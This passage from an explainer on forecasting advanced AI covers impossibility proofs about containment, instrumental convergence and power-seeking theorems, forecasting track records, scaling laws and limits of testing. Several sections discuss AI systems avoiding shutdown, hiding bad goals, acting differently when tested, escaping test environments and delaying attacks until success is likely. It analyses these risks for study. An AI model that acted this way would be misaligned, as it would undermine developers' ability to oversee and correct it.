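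The available actions also differ. The spectator could spread her probabilities over 20 moves because a chess program can list every legal one, but nobody can list every action available to a system that acts in the world. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century trying to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know the facts it relies on.

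Even in a simple game, a system may have options beyond the moves in the rulebook. The same entry describes a hypothetical program that can't win at noughts and crosses by ordinary play, so it uses its circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The story is far-fetched, but it shows that a guarantee about a game covers only actions within the game.

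Side effects are the most serious difference between chess and real-world tasks. Nobody minds how many pieces the winner of a chess game sacrificed, but a correct forecast that a system will succeed elsewhere can leave out what people care about. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person, because this is the fastest way to run the trials. A prediction that the system would find a cure might have been right, but it would have left out this harm.

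### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Several authors have used theorems about computation to argue that nobody can ever be sure an advanced AI is safe. The theorems are correct, but they imply less about real systems than some of these authors claim.

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem implies, for example, that no procedure can correctly sort all programs into those that ever print the word "hello" and those that don't.

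*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this to harm. Suppose a perfect harm checker could always tell whether running a program would hurt people. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something that hurts people. The new program hurts people if and only if T stops, so checking it for harm would show whether T stops. Since this works for every T, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Therefore, there can be no perfect harm checker.

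Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can guarantee that such a machine stays contained. They also point out that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can determine whether a machine is superintelligent.

CSER, a Cambridge research centre on threats to humanity, replies in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the proof is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers need to check particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Likewise, no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that developers could in principle build a very capable system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

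The proof also does not rule out a checker that makes mistakes in only one direction. A program with no loops or other way of repeating an instruction must eventually stop. A checker can therefore certify programs without repetition and reject the rest. It will reject many programs that would have stopped, but it will never certify one that runs forever. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concedes that procedures can check a program's structure, but treats this as irrelevant because safety concerns what a system does. The loop example shows that structure can sometimes guarantee behaviour.

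Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling systems. They doubt that a machine built to tackle epidemics or poverty could work within such restrictions. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering that their theorem doesn't prove.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use a puzzle about simple machines to show how hard such checks are in practice. Among machines with a given number of internal states, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, and when they wrote, mathematicians had settled the question only for machines with fewer than five states. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that a machine found in 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver. So people can sometimes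 solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, although this one took decades for a machine far simpler than any modern AI.

Real computers have finite memory, so in practice the time needed for checking may matter more than undecidability. Many neural networks contain units that are either on or off for a given input. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and co-authors that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known method for solving NP-complete problems is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists.

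This is a worst-case result, and typical cases may be much easier. For example, airlines schedule their crews every day, even though the general scheduling problem is at least as hard. Katz and his colleagues verified several properties of networks with 300 such units, designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. But today's leading AI models are vastly larger, and "does not harm people" is much harder to define than a rule about when an aircraft should turn.

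CSER accepts that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, and that their unintended consequences could be a major source of risk. Its examples of predictable software make its case look somewhat stronger than it is, because engineers wrote those programs line by line. Much of a modern AI model consists of billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted, and researchers still struggle to interpret them. This difficulty is a stronger reason than Rice's theorem to doubt that anyone can predict a superintelligence, but better research could weaken it.

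### What observers may still be able to predict

Physical laws rule out some outcomes no matter how intelligent a system is. For example, nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a system can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and its resources can't grow exponentially forever. But this limit does little to constrain a system on Earth, because light could travel halfway around the planet in less than a tenth of a second.

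More specific limits are more useful, but people can misjudge what they cover. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals, because chemists know the relevant rules very precisely. That seems right, but the rule excludes only the chemical method, and physicists have turned lead into gold in a particle accelerator. He also quotes the opposing argument that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people could do in the twentieth, and that it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of nature.

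A system that runs on computers needs chips and electricity. If one copy needs 10 kilowatts, a 100-megawatt data centre can run at most 10,000 copies at a time. An observer could work out this limit without understanding what the copies were doing. The limit would rise if someone, or the system itself, found a way to run each copy on less power.

Developers can also try to settle some facts about a system in advance. If engineers can reliably give a system a particular goal, they can predict that it will pursue that goal, and a more intelligent system will pursue it more resourcefully. Bostrom calls this predictability through design competence. Deep Blue's programmers relied on this when they judged the program's design without knowing its moves. A mathematical proof can make such a prediction more secure, but it applies to a description of the machine, which may leave something out, as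 it did with the imaginary radio in the game of noughts and crosses.

Large-scale behaviour may be predictable even when the details aren't. Engineers can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found simple models that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some processes whose details nobody can calculate without running every step. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence's effects on society would be predictable in the same way. Bostrom once suggested that they might be if many such systems competed, because economic reasoning would then predict some of the systems' behaviour.

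### Would different goals lead to similar behaviour?

The most disputed kind of prediction doesn't require knowing a system's final goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that warns of extinction from AI, compares these agents to drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all need to refuel sometimes.

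Bostrom's list of intermediate goals includes staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He argues that even a modest final goal could lead an agent to pursue them. An agent whose goal was to make 32 paperclips could never be certain that it had made 32. If acquiring extra resources had no downside, it could keep acquiring them to check again. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it. He also warns that the thesis predicts what kinds of things an agent will seek, but not the specific actions it will take to get them.

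#### From useful to worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. He writes that a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would defeat its purpose by gathering resources first.

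To see how much of the thesis holds, Gallow imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices it would be more likely than chance to make. He finds biases towards leaving less to luck, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or the other items on Bostrom's list. Having more choices later may overlap with survival or power in a particular decision, but it isn't the same as either.

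*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires. It argues that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. A defender of Bostrom could answer that the agent still has the goal when it decides whether to allow the change, and can foresee that the change will make the goal less likely to be achieved.

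Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe has to show that AI agents would want power strongly enough to disempower humanity to get it. Most people want money, for example, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which may seek power without destroying every competitor.

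Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer quickly, as in Russell's scenario, and it answered that it would not. Thorstad presents this as evidence that AI systems can weigh competing aims. The answer shows that a model can recognise what is wrong with the scenario, but it is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do. Thorstad also notes that a system with bad goals might have a reason to hide them.

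#### Counting the goals that favour survival

Alexander Turner and co-authors tried to formalize the argument in 2021. Roughly, they proved that keeping options open is the best choice for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. In a simplified version, an agent will end up permanently either switched off or in one of two places in a room. These three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the best state is in the room, so the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. If the room had 99 places and every state had a different reward, the agent would do better by avoiding shutdown in 99 percent of the orders.

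Thorstad replies by replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 900 states and the room has 99, the best state is in Dreamland in about 90 percent of the possible orderings of the states. By the same reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay, and developers could make AI safe by adding enough harmless states.

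Few people would trust that solution, since a sensible agent would probably treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will choose, and shutdown being only one state doesn't show that they will avoid it. As with Alexander's 50 percent rule, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

#### When power is a useful predictor

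In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes. He proves that, on several versions of this definition, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose more power. But he also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options by power.

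An example with ten possible outcomes illustrates his proof. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25 percent, leaving each of the rest at about 8 percent. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other nine should take the first option, which makes a good result certain instead of 92 percent likely. An agent that wants only one of the ten should take the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance of success instead of 11 percent. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't say which option gives it more power in a sense that predicts its choice.

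The difficulty largely disappears if one option offers nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome would do nearly as well as possible, whatever its goal. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument from common incentives is more predictive for systems with a good chance of taking almost complete control, unless the attempt would have serious downsides for them or they could already expect to do well without it. The argument is much less predictive in a world of many rivals, where bids for power are risky. To forecast from incentives, forecasters therefore have to estimate how much power a system could realistically gain, which is part of what people disagree about.

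Gallow and Tarsney both treat the agent's goals as random because they are modelling an observer who knows nothing about them. Developers don't choose goals at random, and Gallow acknowledges that training a system for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task. Evidence about how training shapes goals could therefore make the results for random goals much less relevant, whether that evidence suggests more risk or less. Tarsney says that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Neither his theorems nor the objections to them establish whether the chance is close to 50 percent or low for a system that people have trained.

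## How well have forecasts and tests predicted more capable AI?

Theorems about incentives can't show how likely a trained system is to seek power, so people also look at evidence. They can now compare some past forecasts about AI with what happened. Developers and researchers test today's systems, partly to learn what later ones might do.

### Early predictions and a misread spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They found that the experts contradicted each other considerably, and that the most common prediction was 15 to 25 years away. If people in 1965, 1985 and 2005 all expect AI in twenty years, they are predicting 1985, 2005 and 2025, and at most one group can be right. This pattern suggests that the dates reflect forecasters' habits more than knowledge of AI.

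Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this finding came from a mistake. The public dataset has no column that separates experts from non-experts. It does have a column for how each person reached their prediction, and 62 predictions are marked "expert authority" there. The original comparison had the same number of experts, which suggests that it used this entry to identify them. But the entry covers non-experts who relied on expert opinion and leaves out experts who gave a model or an argument. Some people, including I. J. Good, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made the error.

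Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the people did for a living:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, but the groups seem to differ. This doesn't show that AGI researchers know more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, and optimistic predictions may be more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies no other plausible large biases. It guesses that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

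### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

More recent forecasts are easier to score because the questions were precise. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, putting 172 questions to 169 experts and generalist "superforecasters". The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores for the first 38 questions with known answers.

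Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, the test of academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

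The table is better evidence of one large error than of four separate ones. All four outcomes depended on progress in language models, so one wrong belief about that progress could explain every miss. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023) gives a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four outcomes would happen, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent, which they weren't.

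The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least thirty times as much as they did. A rule such as "experts always underestimate new technology" would have failed on these questions.

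Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend.

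### Newer forecasts, and how they moved

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent.

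The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14 percent forecast for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so they were off by about three. Earlier models had already solved three problems between them, though none had solved more than one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel also forecast METR's "time horizon" in spring 2026. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed,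 METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Both medians will prove too low if the record rises by another half an hour before the end of December.

The same people gave distant dates for AGI, under the institute's demanding definition. An affordable system had to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in it. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. Together these imply a probability of roughly 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Inferring from the panel's low forecast for the programming problems that this date is also too late assumes that scores on programming tests and the ability to do every office job advance together.

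Most long-run forecasts have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

Forecasters can reasonably revise their forecasts, but if their probabilities are well judged, they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If a forecaster says 20 percent today and is sure that next year's evidence will raise this to 30, the forecaster should say 30 now. A long series of revisions in one direction therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that forecasters react too little to new evidence. One big surprise, such as the quality of recent language models, could instead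 have moved everyone at once.

Some prominent forecasts also moved later. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said AGI was a decade away. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for a related milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That estimate was for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The two milestones aren't identical, but a government that planned around his dates would have had to change its plan twice in well under a year.

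### Why accuracy on short questions may not carry over

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried about catastrophe, so we cannot currently use short-run accuracy to decide whether to trust the optimists or the pessimists about the long run. The analysis used 38 questions, only some of them about AI, so it could have missed a weak link.

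Forecasts are likely to be less accurate the further ahead they look, partly because small errors about growth compound. According to Sarma and colleagues, METR's time horizon at 50 percent success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and may since have sped up. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of seven months and it turns out to be four, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year, because the horizon will have grown 8-fold instead of 3.3-fold. After five years, it will be too low by a factor of 86.

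An error in the growth rate affects forecasts of when AI will reach a given level less than forecasts of what level it will reach by a given date. For the length of software tasks AI can complete to grow from one hour to a working month of 160 hours, it has to double about 7.3 times. That takes 51 months at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, and 29 months at the faster rate of one every four, so a forecaster who picks the wrong rate misses the date by less than two years. But even a correct date for month-long software tasks wouldn't show how such systems would affect jobs or security, which is what most people want to learn from a long-run forecast.

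Long-run questions are also harder to pose. A forecasting site needs criteria that someone can check, so it usually replaces "AGI" with a list of specific achievements. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the sites' dates too early, because a narrow target is easier to reach than a broad one. In prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, a bet on 2050 also ties up money for decades. AI researchers are rarely trained forecasters, and superforecasters are rarely AI experts. The scores above give no clear reason to prefer either group.

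### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. If investors believe AGI will arrive by 2030, they put money into companies trying to build it, which may make it arrive sooner.

Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The industry then planned around the trend, and companies knew they would fall behind if they missed it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The trend lasted partly because companies worked to meet it, so its long success isn't clear evidence that technological trends are easy to predict.

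A warning can prevent the event it forecasts, which makes the forecast hard to judge. Suppose a respected forecaster gives a 40 percent chance of a major AI-assisted attack on hospitals within two years, hospitals improve their security, and no attack happens. The forecast may have been too high, or it may have prevented the attack, but its score is the same either way. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving separate probabilities for what happens if hospitals act and if they don't, though they can check only one of the two.

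### Which signals are most robust

If particular dates are unreliable, a decision-maker can ask whether other signals are better. Sarma and colleagues rate six of them:

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High | Computing power is necessary for capable AI but may not be enough |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters may be biased |
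| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | New designs or training methods could break them |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions matter a lot |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | No agreement across disciplines about how fast AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it has predicted anything. They are most convincing for computing power, which researchers can count. The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010.

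The high ratings for investment and for forecasts moving earlier are more doubtful. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the companies that invest most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions, so their spending and forecasts can reinforce each other. They also warn that forecasters share social circles and incentives, which can lead to shared errors. If ten forecasts all move earlier because the forecasters read the same essay, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent forecasts.

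Language models wrote most of the first draft of Sarma and colleagues' text. The human authors directed and revised it, and they say they checked every reference. They corrected wrong citations and outdated facts in the models' drafts, but the published version still repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken claim about experts. Checking the reference wouldn't have caught this mistake, because the claim does appear in their paper.

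### What scaling laws predict

The scaling laws in the ranking are the main reason many researchers think AI progress is predictable. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power and data. In a simple version,

L = a × C^(−b),

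where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. This 11 percent reduction is the same whether the budget goes from $1 million to $10 million or from $100 million to $1 billion. A company can therefore train several small models, fit the curve, and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying for it.

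But few people care about loss for its own sake. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a 1 percent improvement might come from better chemistry, jokes or Polish spelling, and the curve doesn't show which.

A model's conduct is even less closely related to the loss that the curve measures. After the initial training, developers train a model further to follow instructions and behave as they want. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can substantially change how well a model does tasks, with no increase in the computing power used for the initial training. Later training can also change whether a model refuses a dangerous request. Two models with the same loss after initial training could therefore behave very differently.

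### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and co-authors used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that seem absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Many people took this as evidence that nobody could forecast the next model's abilities. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the tests.

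To see how, take a problem with ten steps, where a model gets credit only if every step is right, and suppose that it is equally likely to get each step right:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model's skill at each step improves steadily, but its score on complete answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises rapidly. A researcher who measured single steps could have predicted the rise.

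Finer measurement doesn't remove the practical problem, because someone worried about a ten-step cyberattack cares about whole attacks, and a model that completes seven steps may do no harm. It also leaves some irregularities, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of what small models can tell researchers about large ones. Larger models do worse on some tasks, and on others performance falls with size and then recovers.

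### Can researchers now predict abilities in advance?

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that scaling trends can sometimes predict performance on particular tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-analysed existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls. Performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

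*Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 result that a model's loss corresponds closely to its abilities as long as the training data stay the same, even if its size and design change. This is useful to a developer comparing designs on the same data, but less useful to an outsider predicting a competitor's next model, since companies often change their data and rarely publish the details.

Better measurement helps too. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that can detect very low success rates. An ordinary test with one attempt per problem can't distinguish a success rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero. If researchers can measure such rates in small models and see them growing, they can project when a larger model will succeed regularly. Another group trained small models further on a task, which made the ability appear earlier,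 and used the results to estimate when it would appear without the extra training.

*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) fitted a fairly simple formula that predicts a model's performance from its training computing power and the amount of relevant text it receives with a question. The formula also worked well on models that the researchers had left out of the fitting, across a thousandfold range of computing power. However, the main models were two versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

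Researchers can also look inside a model for early signs of an ability, rather than extending a trend. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did this with 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points. It studied "induction", roughly the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler component that looks at the previous word. The time at which this component formed predicted when induction would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models developed induction in exactly the same order as they developed the component. Induction typically appeared after the component by about 15 percent of the whole training run.

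Howe also tried to make the method fail. He built an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful by itself and trained ten models that couldn't develop induction. The warning sign appeared in all ten, all false alarms. A combined sign that included more of the mechanism gave no false alarms. This is promising, but the method works only for abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand, and so far only in small models. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model would plan a deception, for example.

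*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) deals with larger systems. It compared forecasting methods on past data, then used the best ones to predict scores on three tests of AI agents, which are systems that take many actions in a row. The tests covered software repair, cybersecurity and AI research. The researchers chose difficult tests whose solutions were easy to verify. This makes sense for scoring a forecast, but it leaves out qualities like honesty, which have no answer key.

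All of these methods start from an ability that someone has already named, so none of them would have identified abilities in the next model that nobody had thought to test.

### What a test score leaves out

A test no longer measures progress well once models answer nearly all of its questions correctly. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that leading models now score above 90 percent on MMLU. If one model scores 91 percent and its successor 92, the successor might be slightly or enormously better, because the test has few questions left that could show the difference. Researchers respond by writing harder tests, but a new test has no long record of scores from which to extend a trend.

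High scores can also exaggerate ability. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57 percent of the time. This suggests the model may have seen the questions during training. Companies can also tune a model for a particular test. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public ranking differed substantially from the one it released.

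Other errors make a model look less capable than it is. It may succeed at tasks it failed in testing if developers later give it better tools or further training, so a failed test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which makes good behaviour during a test less reassuring.

Even accurate test results need interpretation. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate if AI systems achieved certain results on tests of AI research. The survey was a small pilot, and METR reports significant disagreement about what such results would imply.

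### From weaker models to stronger ones

Suppose a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 independent trials. If its true rate of dangerous behaviour were 0.3 percent, it would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing every trial, so the true rate is probably lower. This result is useful evidence about that model under those conditions, but it may be weak evidence about the next model.

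A clean record can have two explanations. A model might never break out of its test environment because training has made it unwilling to, or because it can't find a flaw in the software. Unwillingness might carry over to a more capable successor with similar training, but a lack of skill offers protection only until a successor has the skill. More trials of the weaker model won't show which explanation is right unless researchers give it an easy way out and see whether it takes it.

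This is much less of a problem if progress is gradual. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, before it does so dramatically. Each generation would be only a little more capable than the one before, and researchers could check their predictions against each one. Some methods can already predict loss for models with about twenty times the training computing power, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. At the growth rates above, that is roughly two years of progress. Developers who repeated the exercise with each new model would never have to predict very far ahead.

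A "gradual" takeoff can still be very fast. Christiano's version of a slow takeoff requires the world economy to double over four years, growing about 19 percent a year, before it first doubles in one year. People who expect a faster takeoff think AI systems could do so much AI research that years of progress would fit into months, perhaps inside a company before outsiders noticed. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to hold progress back even if AI does much of the research.

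The most direct evidence would be how much AI is already speeding up AI research, but Sarma and colleagues point out that AI companies hold the best data and that much of what they publish is self-reported. Self-reports can be badly wrong. In a METR experiment with early-2025 AI tools, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with the tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

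Gradual progress in ability would also help only if bad behaviour showed up gradually. If weaker models attempted dangerous things and usually failed, developers would see the failures and have time to respond. But a system that could judge its own chances might not try until it expected to succeed, so the first attempt anyone saw could succeed.

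## How can one choose without agreed probabilities?

People disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is, and neither track records nor tests have settled who is right. Companies and governments still have to choose how fast to build it. They could act on a single best-guess probability, work with a range of probabilities, or use a rule that needs none. These methods can lead to opposite choices from the same facts.

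### Does ignorance fit into one number?

Bayesians think that a rational person has a credence in every claim that matters to a decision, however thin the evidence, and revises it as evidence comes in. They argue that people who make a choice act as though they had such credences, even if they never state them. If the council in the flood barrier example builds, it acts as though its credence in a serious flood were above the break-even 5 percent. Bayesians would rather state the credence openly so that others can criticise it.

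The statistician Leonard Savage gave this idea a mathematical form. He proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility under some assignment of probabilities. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written at length on decisions about the far future, points out that Savage's theorem doesn't show that the person believes those probabilities. The council, for example, might build the barrier because voters want one. The usual conditions also require that the person can rank any two options or call them equal, which is roughly what people who distrust single numbers deny.

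The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't single out one set of probabilities, but recommends making a best guess and maximising expected value. The main worry about this advice, discussed in *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), is that the best policy under one person's guess may be terrible under other probabilities that fit the evidence just as well.

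An imprecise probability is a range or set of probabilities, used when the evidence does not support a single number. Philosophers often picture the set as a committee whose members each have a definite credence. James Joyce defends the idea by arguing that incomplete evidence calls for equally incomplete opinions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly defines each term on its likelihood scale as a range of probabilities.

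Someone whose credence is a range can respond differently to slight evidence than someone whose credence is exactly 50 percent. DiGiovanni imagines a person who has studied the arguments about pausing AI development and can't say whether a pause would make extinction more or less likely. Then an open letter calling for a pause, which had 34,000 signatures, gains 6,000 more. If her credence that a pause would help was exactly 50 percent, even this slight evidence should tip her in favour. If her credence was a range from 40 to 70 percent, the new signatures might move both ends up a little and still leave her unable to say. DiGiovanni uses the example to show what imprecise belief is like, not to prove that it is correct. One critic answered that he couldn't imagine being in her position, because if the cases for and against a pause don't seem equally strong to him, one of them must seem stronger.

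Someone who finds a probability of 55 percent arbitrary will probably find a range of 40 to 70 percent arbitrary too, because the ends of a range are also hard to justify. People who defend using ranges concede this but reply that a range is less arbitrary than a single number.

Bayesians can also cite forecasting tournaments, where people who gave precise probabilities for murky political questions did better than chance. A forecaster who had answered "somewhere between 20 and 80 percent" every time would have discarded information. This is good evidence for using precise probabilities on similar questions, but it may not carry over to questions about superintelligence.

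### Ngo on Knightian norms

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that many disagreements about AI risk come from different norms for stating probabilities. Some people report the probability they get from their own model of events. Others follow what he called Knightian norms and expect speakers to leave plenty of room for developments that no current model covers. Ngo wrote that in an unfamiliar field, the hardest part is often knowing which questions to ask. To someone with Knightian norms, "a 90 percent chance of catastrophe" sounds like a claim to see the future better than any human can, so people end up arguing about that claim instead of the reasons behind the number.

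Ngo advised saying something like "I see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive". One listener might translate this into 10 percent and another into 90, but both could then discuss the reasons. He thought the remaining disagreement about how much room to leave for doubt rarely affects what anyone should do.

Some who replied thought Alexander had made a real disagreement sound like a misunderstanding. One read Tyler Cowen, the economist Alexander had attacked, as holding that civilisation has prospered by letting people act on new technology without knowing where it would lead. Pessimists couldn't answer that view by softening their wording.

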